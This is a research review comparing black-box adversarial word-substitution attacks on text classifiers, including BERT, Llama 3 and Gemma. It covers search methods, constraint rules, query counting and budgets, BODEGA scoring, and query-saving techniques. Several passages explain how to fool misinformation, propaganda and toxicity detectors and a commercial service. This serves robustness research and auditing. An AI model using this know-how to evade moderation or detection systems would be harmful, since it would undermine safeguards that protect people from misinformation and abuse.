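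Berger and colleagues conclude that the benchmark's constraints are too strict to compare search methods meaningfully. At a similarity threshold of 0.9, the average word in the vector space has only 0.72 neighbours, so there is little to search. When they lowered the thresholds to 0.7, the random attack succeeded 63.9% of the time with 18 queries, UNK ranking 78.2% with 67, greedy search 84.6% with 209 and beam search 90.2% with 933. Extra queries raised success much more at these lower thresholds, but the returns still diminished. Greedy search gained 6.4 points over ranking with about 140 more queries, and beam search gained another 5.6 points with about 720 more.

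Extra queries can also find texts that shouldn't count as successes. In *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack*, Fazla, Krauter and colleagues (2025) used beams of 10 to 60 texts and fooled BERT on at least 98% of the texts in four of five tasks. In a manual evaluation of their fact-checking examples, however, only 7% kept the original meaning. Their attack took replacements from a masked language model and could delete words, so the wide beam only partly explains the changes in meaning. But a wider search tries more bad replacements and keeps whichever work best on the model.

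### What longer texts cost

Yoo and colleagues found that the number of queries grows linearly with text length for the ranking methods and quadratically for greedy and beam search, as the theory predicts. *Overcoming Black-box Attack Inefficiency with Hybrid and Dynamic Select Algorithms* (Belde, Ramkumar and Rusert, 2025) gives an average length of 157 words for Yelp reviews, about eight times that of MR reviews. According to the averages in the first table, UNK ranking needs 6 times as many queries on Yelp as on MR, the genetic algorithm 7 times, greedy search 17 times, and beam search and particle swarm 31 times.

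Purely quadratic growth would mean about 62 times as many queries. The actual increase is smaller, partly because attacks on long reviews change a smaller share of the words.

Length can also make an attack easier, since a long text offers more places to change. Liu and colleagues left out texts of more than 100 words because almost any method would succeed on them, which makes them little use for comparing searches. They also left out texts of fewer than ten words, which may have no solution.

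Belde and colleagues confirm that ranking can still be enough for long texts. On IMDB reviews, an attack that ranks words one at a time fooled DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, on 99% of the texts with 425 queries on average. The first pass over a review of average length uses about half of these queries. The attack reached 98% against Llama 3, a large language model, with 430 queries, but only 70% against DeBERTa, a later relative of BERT. Belde and colleagues didn't test beam search or particle swarm, so it is unclear whether a search that uses more queries would have fooled DeBERTa more often.

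### Does the original advice hold?

Yoo and colleagues recommend importance ranking for long texts or when time is short, and beam search or particle swarm otherwise. Ranking is the right choice for a small query budget, unless words have so few candidate replacements that ranking them takes more queries than it saves.

The advice is less reliable for long texts when the query budget isn't tight. On Yelp with HowNet, ranking's success rate is within 4.3 points of particle swarm's. With WordNet, ranking succeeds on 55.3% of reviews, compared with 67.3% for beam search and 74.9% for particle swarm. An auditor who used only ranking with WordNet would therefore miss about a quarter of the reviews that particle swarm can alter successfully. PWWS is a sensible intermediate option with HowNet, but with WordNet it gains only 2.9 points over ranking.

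For short texts, greedy search often succeeds nearly as often as beam search with far fewer queries. On MR with HowNet, greedy search provides 25 of the 27.6 points that beam search gains over ranking, with a third of the queries. *Towards Building a Robust Toxicity Predictor* (2024), which tested attacks on toxicity classifiers, also recommends greedy search over beam search and the genetic algorithm. Beam search succeeded more often than greedy search on all three tasks, but the difference was slight on two of them.

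Particle swarm is hard to justify for short texts. In the nine MR and SNLI scenarios, it was never more than 1.2 points better than beam search, and in three it was worse. Its best case is Yelp with WordNet, where it gained 7.6 points over beam search at roughly 200,000 queries per additional success. An auditor who wants to find as many weaknesses as possible might accept that many queries. The results of Lee and colleagues suggest that far fewer may be enough, but they compared their attack with particle swarm only on HowNet candidates.

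## When are two attack results comparable?

Two attacks' success rates are comparable only if both attacks had the same victim model, texts, replacement words and query budget. For query counts to be comparable, the papers must also have averaged them in the same way. Published results rarely meet all these conditions. TextAttack's developers advise against comparing its ready-made attacks directly, because their constraints differ.

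Attacks vary widely in the constraints they place on altered texts. *Rethinking Word-level Adversarial Attack* (Zhan, Yang and colleagues, 2024) lists the settings of eleven attacks. BERT-Attack accepts altered texts with a USE similarity as low as 0.2, while TextFooler requires at least 0.5 and BAE at least 0.8.

The same attack can have different success rates in different studies. TextFooler's original results against BERT on MR imply a success rate of 86.6%. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) reran the attack in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* and got 91.1%, while Zhan and colleagues got 71.8%. The studies used different samples and separately trained copies of BERT, which may explain part of the gap. A five-point difference between two papers is therefore weak evidence that one attack is better.

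### Do the rules matter more than the search?

Morris and colleagues tested this by pairing two search methods, TextFooler's importance ranking and the genetic algorithm, with two sets of rules. One set came from TextFooler. The other raised the minimum similarity between a word and its replacement from 0.5 to 0.9, required a cosine similarity of 0.98 between the sentences, and rejected any swap that added a grammatical error. All four attacks targeted BERT on 1,000 MR reviews.

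| Rules | Search method | Success | Queries | Changed words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler's | Importance ranking | 91.1% | 77 | 18.9% |
| TextFooler's | Genetic algorithm | 95.0% | 3,226 | 17.2% |
| Strict | Importance ranking | 10.6% | 27 | 11.1% |
| Strict | Genetic algorithm | 12.0% | 4,432 | 11.0% |

Switching from TextFooler's search to the genetic algorithm raises the success rate by 3.9 percentage points under TextFooler's rules and 1.4 under the strict ones. Switching from the strict rules to TextFooler's raises it by more than 80 points with either search method. The table shows that TextFooler's published success rate was higher than the original genetic attack's because its rules were looser, although the higher rate made its search look better.

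Zhan and colleagues ran a broader test with eight attacks. They kept each attack's search method and replaced its rules with one of two standard sets. The strict set, SSIP (Search Space for ImPerceptibility), takes up to 20 candidates per word from HowNet, requires a BERTScore similarity of at least 0.95 and leaves stop words unchanged. The loose set, SSET (Search Space for EffecTiveness), takes 20 candidates per word from RoBERTa, a masked language model related to BERT, and applies no further constraints.

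These are the success rates against BERT on AG News, a dataset of short news articles sorted into four topics:

| Attack | Strict rules (SSIP) | Original rules | Loose rules (SSET) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAE | 9.7% | 17.9% | 81.6% |
| TextFooler | 8.3% | 50.6% | 85.2% |
| TextBugger | 10.8% | 54.4% | 87.3% |
| PWWS | 20.8% | 46.5% | 82.1% |
| Genetic algorithm | 14.8% | 26.0% | 37.2% |
| Faster genetic algorithm | 20.9% | 16.5% | 41.8% |
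| Particle swarm | 25.6% | 56.8% | 94.0% |

TextFooler's success rate rises by 77 points between the strict and the loose rules, and particle swarm's rises by 68. Under any one set of rules, the two attacks' success rates differ by at most 17 points.

BAE, TextFooler and TextBugger all search by importance ranking. Under their original rules, their success rates differ by up to 37 points. Under shared rules, the gap shrinks to 2.5 points with SSIP and 5.6 with SSET. Most of the original difference therefore came from the words each attack was allowed to use, rather than from the quality of the attacks.

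Different rules can reverse the ranking of two attacks. The genetic algorithm beats its faster variant by 9.5 points when each uses its original rules, but the faster variant wins under either of the two shared sets of rules.

The search method still matters, as the gap between particle swarm and the genetic algorithm under the loose rules shows. But to save time, Zhan and colleagues ran both with a population of 10 for 10 rounds instead of the usual 60 for 20 rounds, so the table doesn't show how well either would do with the larger population and more rounds.

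### How many candidates should each word have?

The number of candidate replacements per word is one of the simplest settings to change. Zhan and colleagues raised it from 10 to 50 in attacks on BERT with AG News and changed nothing else in the attack. Queries rose by 121% and the success rate by 19%, while the share of changed words fell by 15%. If the 19% is a relative change, as the other figures appear to be, the ratio of success rate to queries fell by about 46%.

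With more candidates, an attack is more likely to find a strong replacement for each word, so it can stop after fewer swaps. That probably explains why the share of changed words fell. It also helps explain why five times as many candidates only about doubled the number of queries. Another reason is that ranking the words takes the same number of queries however many candidates there are. Zhan and colleagues found that raising the limit changed little for WordNet and HowNet, which list few substitutes per word.

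The improved genetic algorithm considers 50 candidates per word instead of the original's 8, and its new search method may replace the same word more than once. On AG News, it beats the original by 7.0 points when each follows its own rules. With 20 candidates for both, it still leads by 6.2 points under the strict rules and 13.0 under the loose ones, so the new search method does produce a gain.

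### Is the "number of perturbed words" a number?

Zhan and colleagues define their "Pert.#" column as the number of perturbed words, but its values only make sense as percentages. Under the loose rules, TextBugger has a value of 23.16 on MR, where reviews average about 20 words. If this were a count, the attack would have changed more words than a typical review contains. The attack succeeded on 98.4% of the reviews, so the ones it succeeded on can't be much longer than average.

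A comparison with Morris and colleagues also supports this. Zhan and colleagues report a value of 19.61 on MR for TextFooler with its original rules, close to the 18.9% in the table above. Read as percentages, TextFooler's values on AG News are 6.1% under the strict rules, 23.5% under its own and 27.8% under the loose ones.

### What do loose rules give up?

Under loose rules, an attack can count as successful even when the altered text no longer means the same thing as the original. In one example from Morris and colleagues, TextFooler changed a film review's "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to a "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". BERT's label changed from positive to negative, which counted as a success, although a reader might well agree with the new label.

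Such texts were common enough that human judges, on average, didn't agree that TextFooler's changes preserved the meaning. A grammar checker also found more errors than in the original in half of its altered texts. After Morris and colleagues adjusted the rules until judges did agree, on average, success collapsed on all five datasets they tested:

| Dataset | TextFooler's rules | Strict rules |
|---|---|---|
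| IMDB | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| MR | 86.6% | 10.6% |
| SNLI | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| MNLI | 95.1% | 14.8% |

MNLI is a dataset like SNLI, with sentence pairs from a wider range of sources.

Most of the fall comes from the similarity threshold for individual words. When Morris and colleagues removed only that threshold, success on Yelp rose from 5.3% to 74.6%. Removing only the sentence threshold raised it to 22.9%, and removing only the grammar check raised it to 5.8%. A paper that omits its word threshold therefore leaves out one of the most important facts about its result. Papers can also report different word thresholds for the same attack. Jin and colleagues give 0.7 for TextFooler, while Morris and colleagues and Zhan and colleagues give 0.5.

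The low success rates don't prove that BERT is robust. Berger and colleagues pointed out that such a high word threshold leaves little to search. The threshold may also exclude good synonyms whose vectors lie too far apart. Morris and colleagues conclude that models are "relatively robust" to the synonym attacks of the time, and add that other uses may call for less strict rules. Human attackers also have trouble with strict rules. In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021), their success rate dropped to 49% once they had to preserve the sentiment and keep the text natural.

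SSET is looser than TextFooler's rules because it doesn't check whether the text keeps its meaning. An attack may replace "gripping" with "boring" in a film review, and a model that then answers "negative" is right. Zhan and colleagues recommend SSET for measuring robustness and producing training data, but for either purpose someone would first have to check that the original labels still apply.

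Loose rules don't always produce clumsy text. Under its own rules, TextFooler added 1.2 grammatical errors per AG News article. With SSET, its altered articles had about as many errors as the originals, but their USE similarity to the originals fell from 0.87 to 0.81. A grammar check alone would have missed this shift away from the original meaning.

Rules meant to improve quality can have side effects. Zhan and colleagues found that requiring a replacement word to be the same part of speech as the original made the altered texts less surprising to a language model, but added grammatical errors and usually raised the share of changed words slightly. So readers can't tell from the word "strict" alone which aspect of quality a set of rules protects.

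### Three averages for one attack

Suppose an attack fools the model on 50 of 100 texts. It makes 100 queries for each success and 1,000 for each failure, or 5,000 + 50,000 = 55,000 in total. A paper could report any of these averages:

- 100 queries, averaged over the successful attacks
- 550 queries per text, averaged over all 100 texts
- 1,100 queries per success obtained, because the 50 successes required all 55,000 queries

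If s is the success rate, q_s the average for successes and q_f the average for failures, the formulas are:

over successes = q_s

per text = s · q_s + (1 − s) · q_f

per success obtained = q_s + q_f · (1 − s)/s

The choice can determine which attack appears to need fewer queries. A second attack might fool the model on 60 of the 100 texts, using 150 queries per success and 300 per failure. Averaged over successes alone, it needs 50% more queries than the original attack. But it averages only 210 queries over all texts, and its total queries divided by its successes is 350, less than a third of the original attack's 1,100.

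Averaging query counts over successes alone favours attacks that succeed on only the easiest texts. If an attack either succeeds within ten queries or fails, its average will be at most ten, however rarely it succeeds. Yoo and colleagues average over successes, whereas Zhan and colleagues report queries per success obtained.

TextFooler's results on AG News show how much this matters. Each per-text figure in this table is the success rate multiplied by the queries per success.

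| Rules | Success | Queries per success obtained | Queries per text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict (SSIP) | 8.3% | 947 | about 79 |
| Original | 50.6% | 482 | about 244 |
| Loose (SSET) | 85.2% | 314 | about 267 |

The strict attack uses the fewest queries per text because it has few candidates to test and stops early. Per success, however, it uses three times as many queries as the loose attack. An auditor who wants to check 1,000 articles should estimate the total from queries per text, while an attacker who needs 100 working examples should use queries per success.

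### Which queries count?

Counting the first check of the unaltered text as a query makes little difference for an attack that uses hundreds of queries, but it changes the average query count by about 14% for the greedy attacks on SNLI that averaged 7 queries.

Stored replies can make a much bigger difference. For the 20-word review, they cut the number of queries for the genetic algorithm's first population from 600 to about 190. TextAttack stores up to 1,048,576 replies by default. Its developers describe the query counter in the *goal function result* as "How many model queries have been used". That wording doesn't make clear whether a stored reply or the first check counts as a query, so a paper should state its own rule.

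Texts that the model misclassifies before any attack also complicate comparisons. TextAttack records them as skipped, separately from successes and failures. Suppose a model misclassifies 14 of 100 texts, and an attack averages 550 queries on the other 86. If the paper includes the skipped texts at one query each, the average falls to about 473. Counting them as failures would also lower the success rate.

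### Setting a budget

Two attacks can also have the same rules and the same method of counting but different query limits. Li, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Searching for an Effective Defender*, tie the limit to the length of the text. They wanted to compare ways of defending BERT, so every defence had to face attacks of the same strength. Their cap is

B = K · L

where K is the maximum number of candidates per word and L is the number of words. They chose K = 50 because longer lists hardly lowered the model's accuracy any further. AG News articles average 44 words, which gives a cap of 2,200 queries. For IMDB reviews, with an average of 208 words, it is 10,400.

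This cap of 50 · L queries hardly restricts a ranking attack. TextFooler uses at most one query per word to rank the words and 50 per word to test candidates, or 51 · L in total, so the cap could cut off at most the last L queries of a search through the whole text. Against undefended BERT, TextFooler averaged 317 queries on AG News and 488 on IMDB, far below the cap on either dataset.

The same cap is much tighter for population-based methods. If the genetic algorithm tests 50 candidates for each of its 60 initial texts, it can reach 3,000 queries before the second generation begins. Li and colleagues found in preliminary tests that the genetic algorithm and particle swarm did poorly under the cap, and they left both out of the benchmark. They derived the cap from how greedy attacks work, so it is reasonable for testing defences against those attacks but a poor basis for claiming that greedy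 search is better in general.

A fixed query cap tests an attack differently from a cap that grows with the length of the text. Guo and colleagues set a fixed cap of between 50 and 150 queries for an MR review, whereas the formula K · L would allow 1,000 for a 20-word review. A fixed cap is more realistic if a service limits the number of requests per user, because that limit may not depend on how long each text is. But 150 queries aren't enough to rank every word in an average IMDB review.

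Li and colleagues also cap the share of changed words, at 30% for AG News and 10% for IMDB. On texts of average length, these caps permit 13 and 20 changes respectively. They write that without such a cap, some attacks change every word in a sentence. When Zhan and colleagues ran TextFooler with its original rules, it changed an average of 23.5% of the words in AG News texts, so a 10% cap would turn many of those successes into failures.

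Comparisons between defences also depend on whether the defender knows the attacker's list of synonyms. SAFER, a defence that averages the model's answers over many randomly altered copies of a text, kept BERT's accuracy under TextFooler on AG News at 31.8% with its own list and 46.6% with the attacker's. Li and colleagues recommend testing defences without access to the attacker's list, since a real defender can't choose which synonyms an attacker will use.

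### One score for success and similarity

A minimum similarity treats a text just above the threshold as a full success and one just below it as a failure. BODEGA, a benchmark for attacks on models that detect misinformation, uses a sliding scale instead. Przybyła, Shvets and Saggion (2023), in *Verifying the Robustness of Automatic Credibility Assessment*, define the score for an original text x and an altered text x′ as

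BODEGA score = confusion × semantic similarity × character similarity

Confusion is 1 if the model changes its decision and 0 if it doesn't. Semantic similarity comes from BLEURT, a model trained to judge how closely two sentences agree in meaning. Character similarity is

1 − (edit distance) / (length of the longer text)

where the edit distance is the smallest number of letters that someone would have to add, delete or replace to turn one text into the other. The final score is the average over all texts, with failures counting as 0.

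In one benchmark example, BERT-Attack changed "Despite the hysteria of the left" to "Given the hysteria of the left", and the model no longer classified the sentence as propaganda. Turning "Despite" into "Given" takes six character edits in a sentence of about 130 characters, so the character similarity is about 0.95. If the BLEURT similarity were 0.80, the score would be 1 × 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.76. The new word turns a contrast into a reason, which character similarity can't measure, although Przybyła and colleagues call the change in meaning small.

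The BODEGA score is most useful for exposing attacks that look excellent by success rate and query count but don't preserve the original text. SCPN, an attack that paraphrases whole texts, changed the models' decisions on 82% of articles in the hyperpartisan news task, using only 12 queries per text. But its output had a semantic similarity of 0.09 to the original articles and a character similarity of 0.02, and its BODEGA score was 0.00.

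BODEGA sets no query limit, because services differ in how many attempts they allow. It separately reports the average number of queries over all texts. These are some of the results, averaged over four victim models: an LSTM-based network, BERT and two versions of Google's Gemma language model.

| Task | Attack | BODEGA score | Decisions changed | Queries per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Propaganda sentences | Genetic algorithm | 0.49 | 84% | 887 |
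| Propaganda sentences | BERT-Attack | 0.46 | 72% | 76 |
| Propaganda sentences | TextFooler | 0.41 | 72% | 62 |
| Hyperpartisan news | BERT-Attack | 0.56 | 90% | 910 |
| Hyperpartisan news | PWWS | 0.37 | 79% | 2,052 |
| Hyperpartisan news | BAE | 0.36 | 60% | 589 |
| Hyperpartisan news | DeepWordBug | 0.25 | 33% | 391 |

On the propaganda sentences, the genetic algorithm gains 0.03 over BERT-Attack but uses nearly 12 times as many queries. On the news articles, DeepWordBug, which changes letters rather than words, uses the fewest queries per text of the four attacks shown. However, dividing queries per text by the share of decisions changed gives about 1,180 queries per success for DeepWordBug and about 1,010 for BERT-Attack.

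Two attacks can have similar total scores but very different component scores. PWWS and BAE are 0.01 apart on the news articles, but PWWS changes 19 percentage points more decisions and BAE stays closer to the original meaning. Someone who needs a high success rate would choose PWWS, while someone who needs faithful texts would choose BAE, so the components are worth reading alongside the total.

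BODEGA's share of changed decisions also differs from the usual attack success rate, because its untargeted tests count any change of decision, even one that corrects the model's mistake. In its targeted tests, the attacker alters only misinformation that the model had correctly identified. For BERT on rumour detection, the best score is 0.20 in the untargeted test, from an attack that used 4,425 queries per text, and 0.39 in the targeted test, from an attack that used 174.

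Each attack in BODEGA also keeps its own source of replacements. The benchmark therefore compares complete attacks, and a high score doesn't show whether the search or the choice of words produced it. Its shared tasks and scoring still make results from different papers easier to compare if the victim models match. For example, *Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models* (2024) uses the same four tasks and the same types of victim model.

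The BODEGA score does not depend on the number of queries. *OpenFact at CheckThat! 2024* (2024) describes an entry to a competition that used the score, and the team's stated aim was to maximise it. An attack built for that purpose can make thousands of queries without lowering its score. For an attacker limited to 100 queries, neither the score nor the average number of queries shows on how many texts the attack would succeed within that limit.

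## Which techniques cut the number of queries, and what do they give up?

On a long text, ranking the words can use up a small query budget before the attack tests any replacements. Researchers have tried to save queries by testing fewer synonyms when ranking words, predicting which altered text to send next, reusing results from other texts, and testing whole groups of words at once. Most of these attacks are score-based, so the attacker still needs the model's class probabilities. One approach learns its replacements in advance and needs only the predicted label during the attack, or no reply at all.

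### Testing a sample of the synonyms

PWWS uses most of its queries to test every synonym before its first swap. *A Strong Baseline for Query Efficient Attacks in a Black Box Setting* (Maheshwary, Maheshwary and Pudi, 2021) tests only a sample of them.

Their attack multiplies two scores for each word. One is a weight α_i from an attention model, a neural network that weights each word in a text while classifying it. The attacker trains this model in advance on a different dataset from the victim's, such as Yelp reviews for an attack on an IMDB classifier. A single pass through the attention model then gives the weights for all the words without querying the victim model.

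The other score relies on locality-sensitive hashing, which sorts similar vectors into the same bucket. The attack creates one altered text per synonym and converts each text into a vector u with USE. It then draws five random vectors r and computes one bit for each:

h_r(u) = 1 if r · u ≥ 0, and 0 otherwise

Texts with the same five bits share a bucket, so there are at most 2^5 = 32 buckets per word. The attacker sends one random text from each bucket to the victim model, and the largest drop in probability is the word's score P_i. The attacker then sorts the words by α_i · P_i, highest first.

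Two vectors 18 degrees apart agree on each bit with a probability of 0.9, so they agree on all five bits, and share a bucket, only 59% of the time (0.9^5). To reduce such splits, the attack repeats the hashing 15 times and keeps the round with the fewest buckets. A split adds only one query. Putting two synonyms in the same bucket may do more harm, because the attack then tests only one of them, and synonyms with similar USE vectors can have very different effects on the victim model.

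If the ten synonyms of each word in the 20-word review fall into three buckets, ranking takes 60 queries. Three swaps bring the total to at most 90, compared with 223 for PWWS and 50 for TextFooler, which ranks each word with a single query. To use fewer queries than TextFooler, the method must save them elsewhere, for instance by not ranking words that have no permitted synonyms or by finding an order that needs fewer swaps.

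Maheshwary and colleagues gave their attack the same candidates and constraints as each competitor. These are the changes for BERT, with the competitor's figure first:

| Competitor | Dataset | Queries | Success | Changed words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PWWS | IMDB | 1,584 → 563 | 97.5% → 96.4% | 5.2% → 7.5% |
| PWWS | Yelp | 1,014 → 366 | 93.8% → 92.6% | 7.3% → 9.9% |
| PWWS | MNLI | 190 → 66 | 96.8% → 95.1% | 7.1% → 9.6% |
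| TextFooler | IMDB | 1,130 → 750 | 98.8% → 98.4% | 9.0% → 6.9% |
| TextFooler | Yelp | 810 → 546 | 94.6% → 93.2% | 5.2% → 6.6% |
| TextFooler | MNLI | 113 → 100 | 85.9% → 86.2% | 11.6% → 11.4% |

The paper claims that its method uses at least 65% fewer queries than PWWS and at least 33% fewer than TextFooler, with a success rate less than 2 points lower. The claim about success holds in every comparison. The reduction in queries relative to PWWS ranges from 62% to 74%, including attacks on an LSTM. Relative to TextFooler it ranges from 12% to 39%, and reaches 33% only on IMDB. The reduction relative to TextFooler is smallest on MNLI, where the texts average ten words and ranking the words already takes few queries.

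The attack also changes 35% to 44% more words than PWWS does against BERT, although the paper says the share of words the attack changes is within 1% of the best competitor's.

In a test of the attack's components on IMDB, with PWWS's candidates, the attack used 563 queries when it ranked words by both scores and 508 when it took them in random order. The ranking therefore doesn't save queries compared with random order, but it raises success from 90.5% to 96.4% and cuts the share of changed words from 13.3% to 7.5%. With attention scores alone, the attack used 851 queries, which is hard to explain because ranking by attention needs no queries and this version changed fewer words than random order did.

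### Predicting which text to try next

The Bayesian optimisation attack by Lee and colleagues has no separate step for testing each word. It fits a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the score of texts the attacker hasn't sent yet and estimates how uncertain each prediction is. The model assumes that similar texts get similar scores, and it measures the similarity of two texts s and s′ as

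K(s, s′) = σ² · Π exp(−1(w_i ≠ w′_i) / β_i), multiplied over all positions i

Here σ² sets the overall scale. Each position i contributes a factor of 1 if the two texts have the same word there, and otherwise a smaller factor that depends on β_i. A different word lowers the similarity by about 10% when β_i = 10 and by about 86% when β_i = 0.5, so a small β_i marks a position where changes matter. The attack estimates these values from the victim model's replies and revises them as more replies arrive, whereas TextFooler ranks the words only once.

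To choose the next texts, the attack calculates the expected improvement,

EI(s) = E[max(g(s) − g*, 0)]

where g(s) is the unknown score of text s and g* is the best score so far. A text can rate highly because the model predicts a good score, or because the prediction is so uncertain that the score might be very good. The attack considers texts that differ from the current best by one word, and sends a varied batch of the most promising ones. It can change the same word more than once, which TextFooler and PWWS can't.

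Long texts make this difficult because the number of combinations grows very quickly. The computation needed to fit the model also grows with the cube of the number of replies, so doubling the replies takes about eight times as much computation. Lee and colleagues therefore divide the text into blocks of consecutive words and search one block at a time. For a 200-word review in blocks of 40, deleting each block once takes five queries and shows which block to search first. The attack also fits the model to a limited selection of past replies, chosen to differ as much as possible from one another.

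The attack fooled BERT on 99.6% of IMDB reviews with 449 queries when it used PWWS's candidates, while PWWS itself reached 97.6% with 1,672. When it used TextFooler's candidates, it reached 99.6% with 339 queries and changed 6.1% of the words, while TextFooler itself reached 99.1% with 712 queries and changed 8.6%. In all six comparisons with the hashing attack on IMDB and Yelp, it used 27% to 46% fewer queries, had a success rate 1 to 6 points higher and changed slightly fewer words.

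On AG News with WordNet candidates, the attack's success rate was 77.4%, compared with 57.1% for PWWS. On the 262 articles where both attacks succeeded, it averaged 154 queries and PWWS averaged 311, so the lower query count doesn't come from a difference in which articles each attack succeeded on.

The attack uses many of its queries to reduce the number of changed words after it has already fooled the model. It keeps looking for a text that still fools the model with fewer changes, and stops only when a set number of queries brings no improvement. Skipping this step cuts the number of queries from 217 to 124 against BERT on AG News, and from 94 to 25 on MR, but leaves more words changed.

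The attack can still take thousands of queries. With HowNet candidates on AG News, it averaged 5,176 queries per article and succeeded on 70.8% of articles. The average includes failed attacks, which probably account for much of the total. Particle swarm needed 65,860 queries for a success rate of 67.2%. The attacker also has to refit the statistical model repeatedly, which the query count doesn't include.

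### Reusing results from other texts

TextFooler starts every text from scratch, even if it has already tested the synonyms of "terrible" in a hundred other reviews. *BufferSearch* (Lv, Wang and colleagues, 2023) keeps a table of how much each replacement lowered the probability of the correct class in earlier texts. It ranks words the same way as TextFooler, so it saves queries only when choosing replacements.

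When a word comes up again in a text with the same label, the attack sorts its candidates by their average effect so far. It takes the one 30% of the way down the list as a benchmark and keeps only candidates that do significantly better in Welch's t-test:

t = (m_c − m_b) / √(s_c²/n_c + s_b²/n_b)

Here m is the average effect, s² the variance and n the number of past trials, each measured for the candidate c and the benchmark b. With 50 candidates, the benchmark is the 15th best, so at most 14 remain. Lv and colleagues set the significance level at 0.3, far looser than the 0.05 common in research, so a candidate can remain on fairly weak evidence.

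The attack used 32.6% fewer queries than TextFooler, averaged over three models and three datasets. These are the results for BERT, with success rates calculated from the accuracy before and after the attack:

| Dataset | TextFooler: queries | BufferSearch: queries | TextFooler: success | BufferSearch: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 145 | 86 | 89.5% | 88.4% |
| Yelp | 502 | 347 | 99.4% | 98.0% |
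| IMDB | 694 | 502 | 87.7% | 87.1% |

BufferSearch changed slightly more words in all nine tests, by 0.1 to 1.8 percentage points. It cut queries by 40% on MR but by only 28% on IMDB, because ranking the words in a long review takes more queries. If that ranking takes about 215 queries for an IMDB review, the number left for testing replacements fell from roughly 480 to 290, a cut of 40%.

Skipping the ranking can save more queries but isn't reliable on long texts. Lv and colleagues ran one of Berger and colleagues' simple random attacks on IMDB. It used 125 queries but had a success rate of only 31%.

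A shared table helps only attackers with many similar texts, because someone who wants to get a single post past a filter has no earlier results to reuse. But expanding the table from about 1,000 texts to 10,000 brought only a slight improvement.

### Learning the replacements in advance

Yu, Chen and He (2024), in *Query-Efficient Textual Adversarial Example Generation for Black-Box Attacks*, collect their statistics before the attack begins. They run PWWS on about 10,000 texts and record its replacements. Each pair of a word w and a replacement c then gets a score, the adversarial boosting preference:

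A(w, c) = N(w, c)/N(w) × average drop in the model's score for the correct class

N(w) is the number of times the word w occurs, and N(w, c) is the number of times PWWS replaced it with c. Suppose "dull" occurs 200 times in negative reviews and PWWS changes it to "drab" 50 times, with an average drop of 0.3. The preference is then (50/200) × 0.3 = 0.075. Each label has its own scores, since the words worth replacing in a positive review differ from those in a negative one.

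The guided version of the attack inserts the highest-scoring replacements one after another and checks the victim model's label after each. Against BERT on MR, this step alone succeeded on 85.2% of reviews with an average of three queries. If it fails, the attack tries random replacements, favouring those with high scores. This raised success to 89.3% and the average to 14 queries. Finally, the attack restores original words wherever doing so leaves the label wrong, which raised the average to 25 queries but reduced the share of changed words from 16.0% to 11.9%. PWWS reached 88.9% success with 398 queries and changed 10.7% of the words.

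The difference is greatest when very few queries are allowed. With a limit of four queries per review, the guided attack succeeded on 71.6% of MR reviews, while PWWS succeeded on none.

A query-free version ranks the words by their best available replacement and replaces the top quarter without checking whether the attack works. Against BERT, it succeeded on 98.7% of IMDB reviews and 68.3% of MR reviews. But in an IMDB review of 253 words, the study's average length, it replaces about 63 words, whereas the guided version changes about 8. Ten volunteers rated 70.8% of its altered MR reviews as natural, compared with 86.5% of the originals.

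"Query-free" describes only the attack itself, and the published averages don't include the queries needed to gather the statistics beforehand. At 398 queries per review, running PWWS on the 9,662 MR texts used for the statistics would take about 3.8 million queries. The guided attack saves 373 queries per review, so an attacker who gathered the statistics from the victim model would have to attack about 10,300 reviews to break even. For IMDB, gathering the statistics would take about 47 million queries.

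An attacker can avoid querying the target during preparation by collecting statistics from a different model, but the attack then succeeds less often. The query-free attack succeeded on 84.6% of MR reviews against an LSTM when the statistics came from that LSTM, but on 49.7% when they came from BERT. Combining several sources and allowing some queries can help. Yu and colleagues pooled statistics from three models and three datasets, then used the guided attack on Amazon's commercial sentiment service. It succeeded on 96% of the reviews, though the test included only 50.

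### Testing groups of words

An attacker can also look for important words by deleting many at a time. An earlier method, BinarySelect, deletes each half of the text in turn, then repeats this on the half whose removal lowers the score more, until one word is left. In a 200-word review, this takes about 16 queries to find one word, compared with 200 for deleting every word separately. However, deleting every word separately ranks all the words in the review, while BinarySelect has to continue its search for each further word. It can also miss an important word if deleting the other words in the same half offsets the effect of deleting that word.

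Belde and colleagues compared the two methods against DistilBERT on IMDB, limiting how many words the attack could change. The query counts include failed attacks.

| Words the attack may change | BinarySelect: queries | BinarySelect: success | Word by word: queries | Word by word: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 48 | 13% | 238 | 18% |
| 15 | 141 | 37% | 279 | 56% |
| No limit | 504 | 98% | 433 | 99% |

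When an attack can change at most three words, BinarySelect uses about 370 queries per successful attack, while the word-by-word method uses about 1,320. Without that limit, BinarySelect loses its advantage because it needs more swaps.

Hybrid Select, a method from Belde and colleagues, splits the text into N parts and keeps splitting until a part contains less than 10% of the words. It then tests the words in that part one by one. A variant starts by deleting whole sentences. Dynamic Select instead chooses N based on the text's length, using a table that the attacker compiles from separate validation texts.

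All these methods used the same WordNet replacements. On IMDB, the sentence variant with N = 3 cut the average number of queries for successful attacks by 15%, from 425 to 362, but success fell by one point and the share of changed words rose by two percentage points. Hybrid Select with N = 3 cut queries by 10% on AG News and 24% on short film reviews from Rotten Tomatoes. The paper's headline reduction is 25.82%, but its example, a fall from 484 queries to 362, compares the new method with BinarySelect rather than with the better word-by-word ranking.

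With a poor choice of N, the sentence variant can use more queries than word-by-word ranking. Against DeBERTa on Yelp, word-by-word ranking used 462 queries, while the sentence variant used 403 with N = 2 and 639 with N = 6. The attacker therefore needs extra texts and queries to tune N.

### Is the saving due to the search?

All five studies also ran PWWS on IMDB, and their query counts for it differ threefold. The victim model was BERT in every study except Hybrid Select, which used DistilBERT.

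| New attack | PWWS: queries | New attack: queries | Same replacement words? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention and hashing | 1,584 | 563 | Yes |
| Bayesian optimisation | 1,672 | 449 | Yes |
| Hybrid Select, by sentence | 1,498 | 362 | Yes, WordNet |
| BufferSearch | 3,241 | 502 | Unclear |
| Boosting preference, guided | 4,681 | 28 | Unclear |

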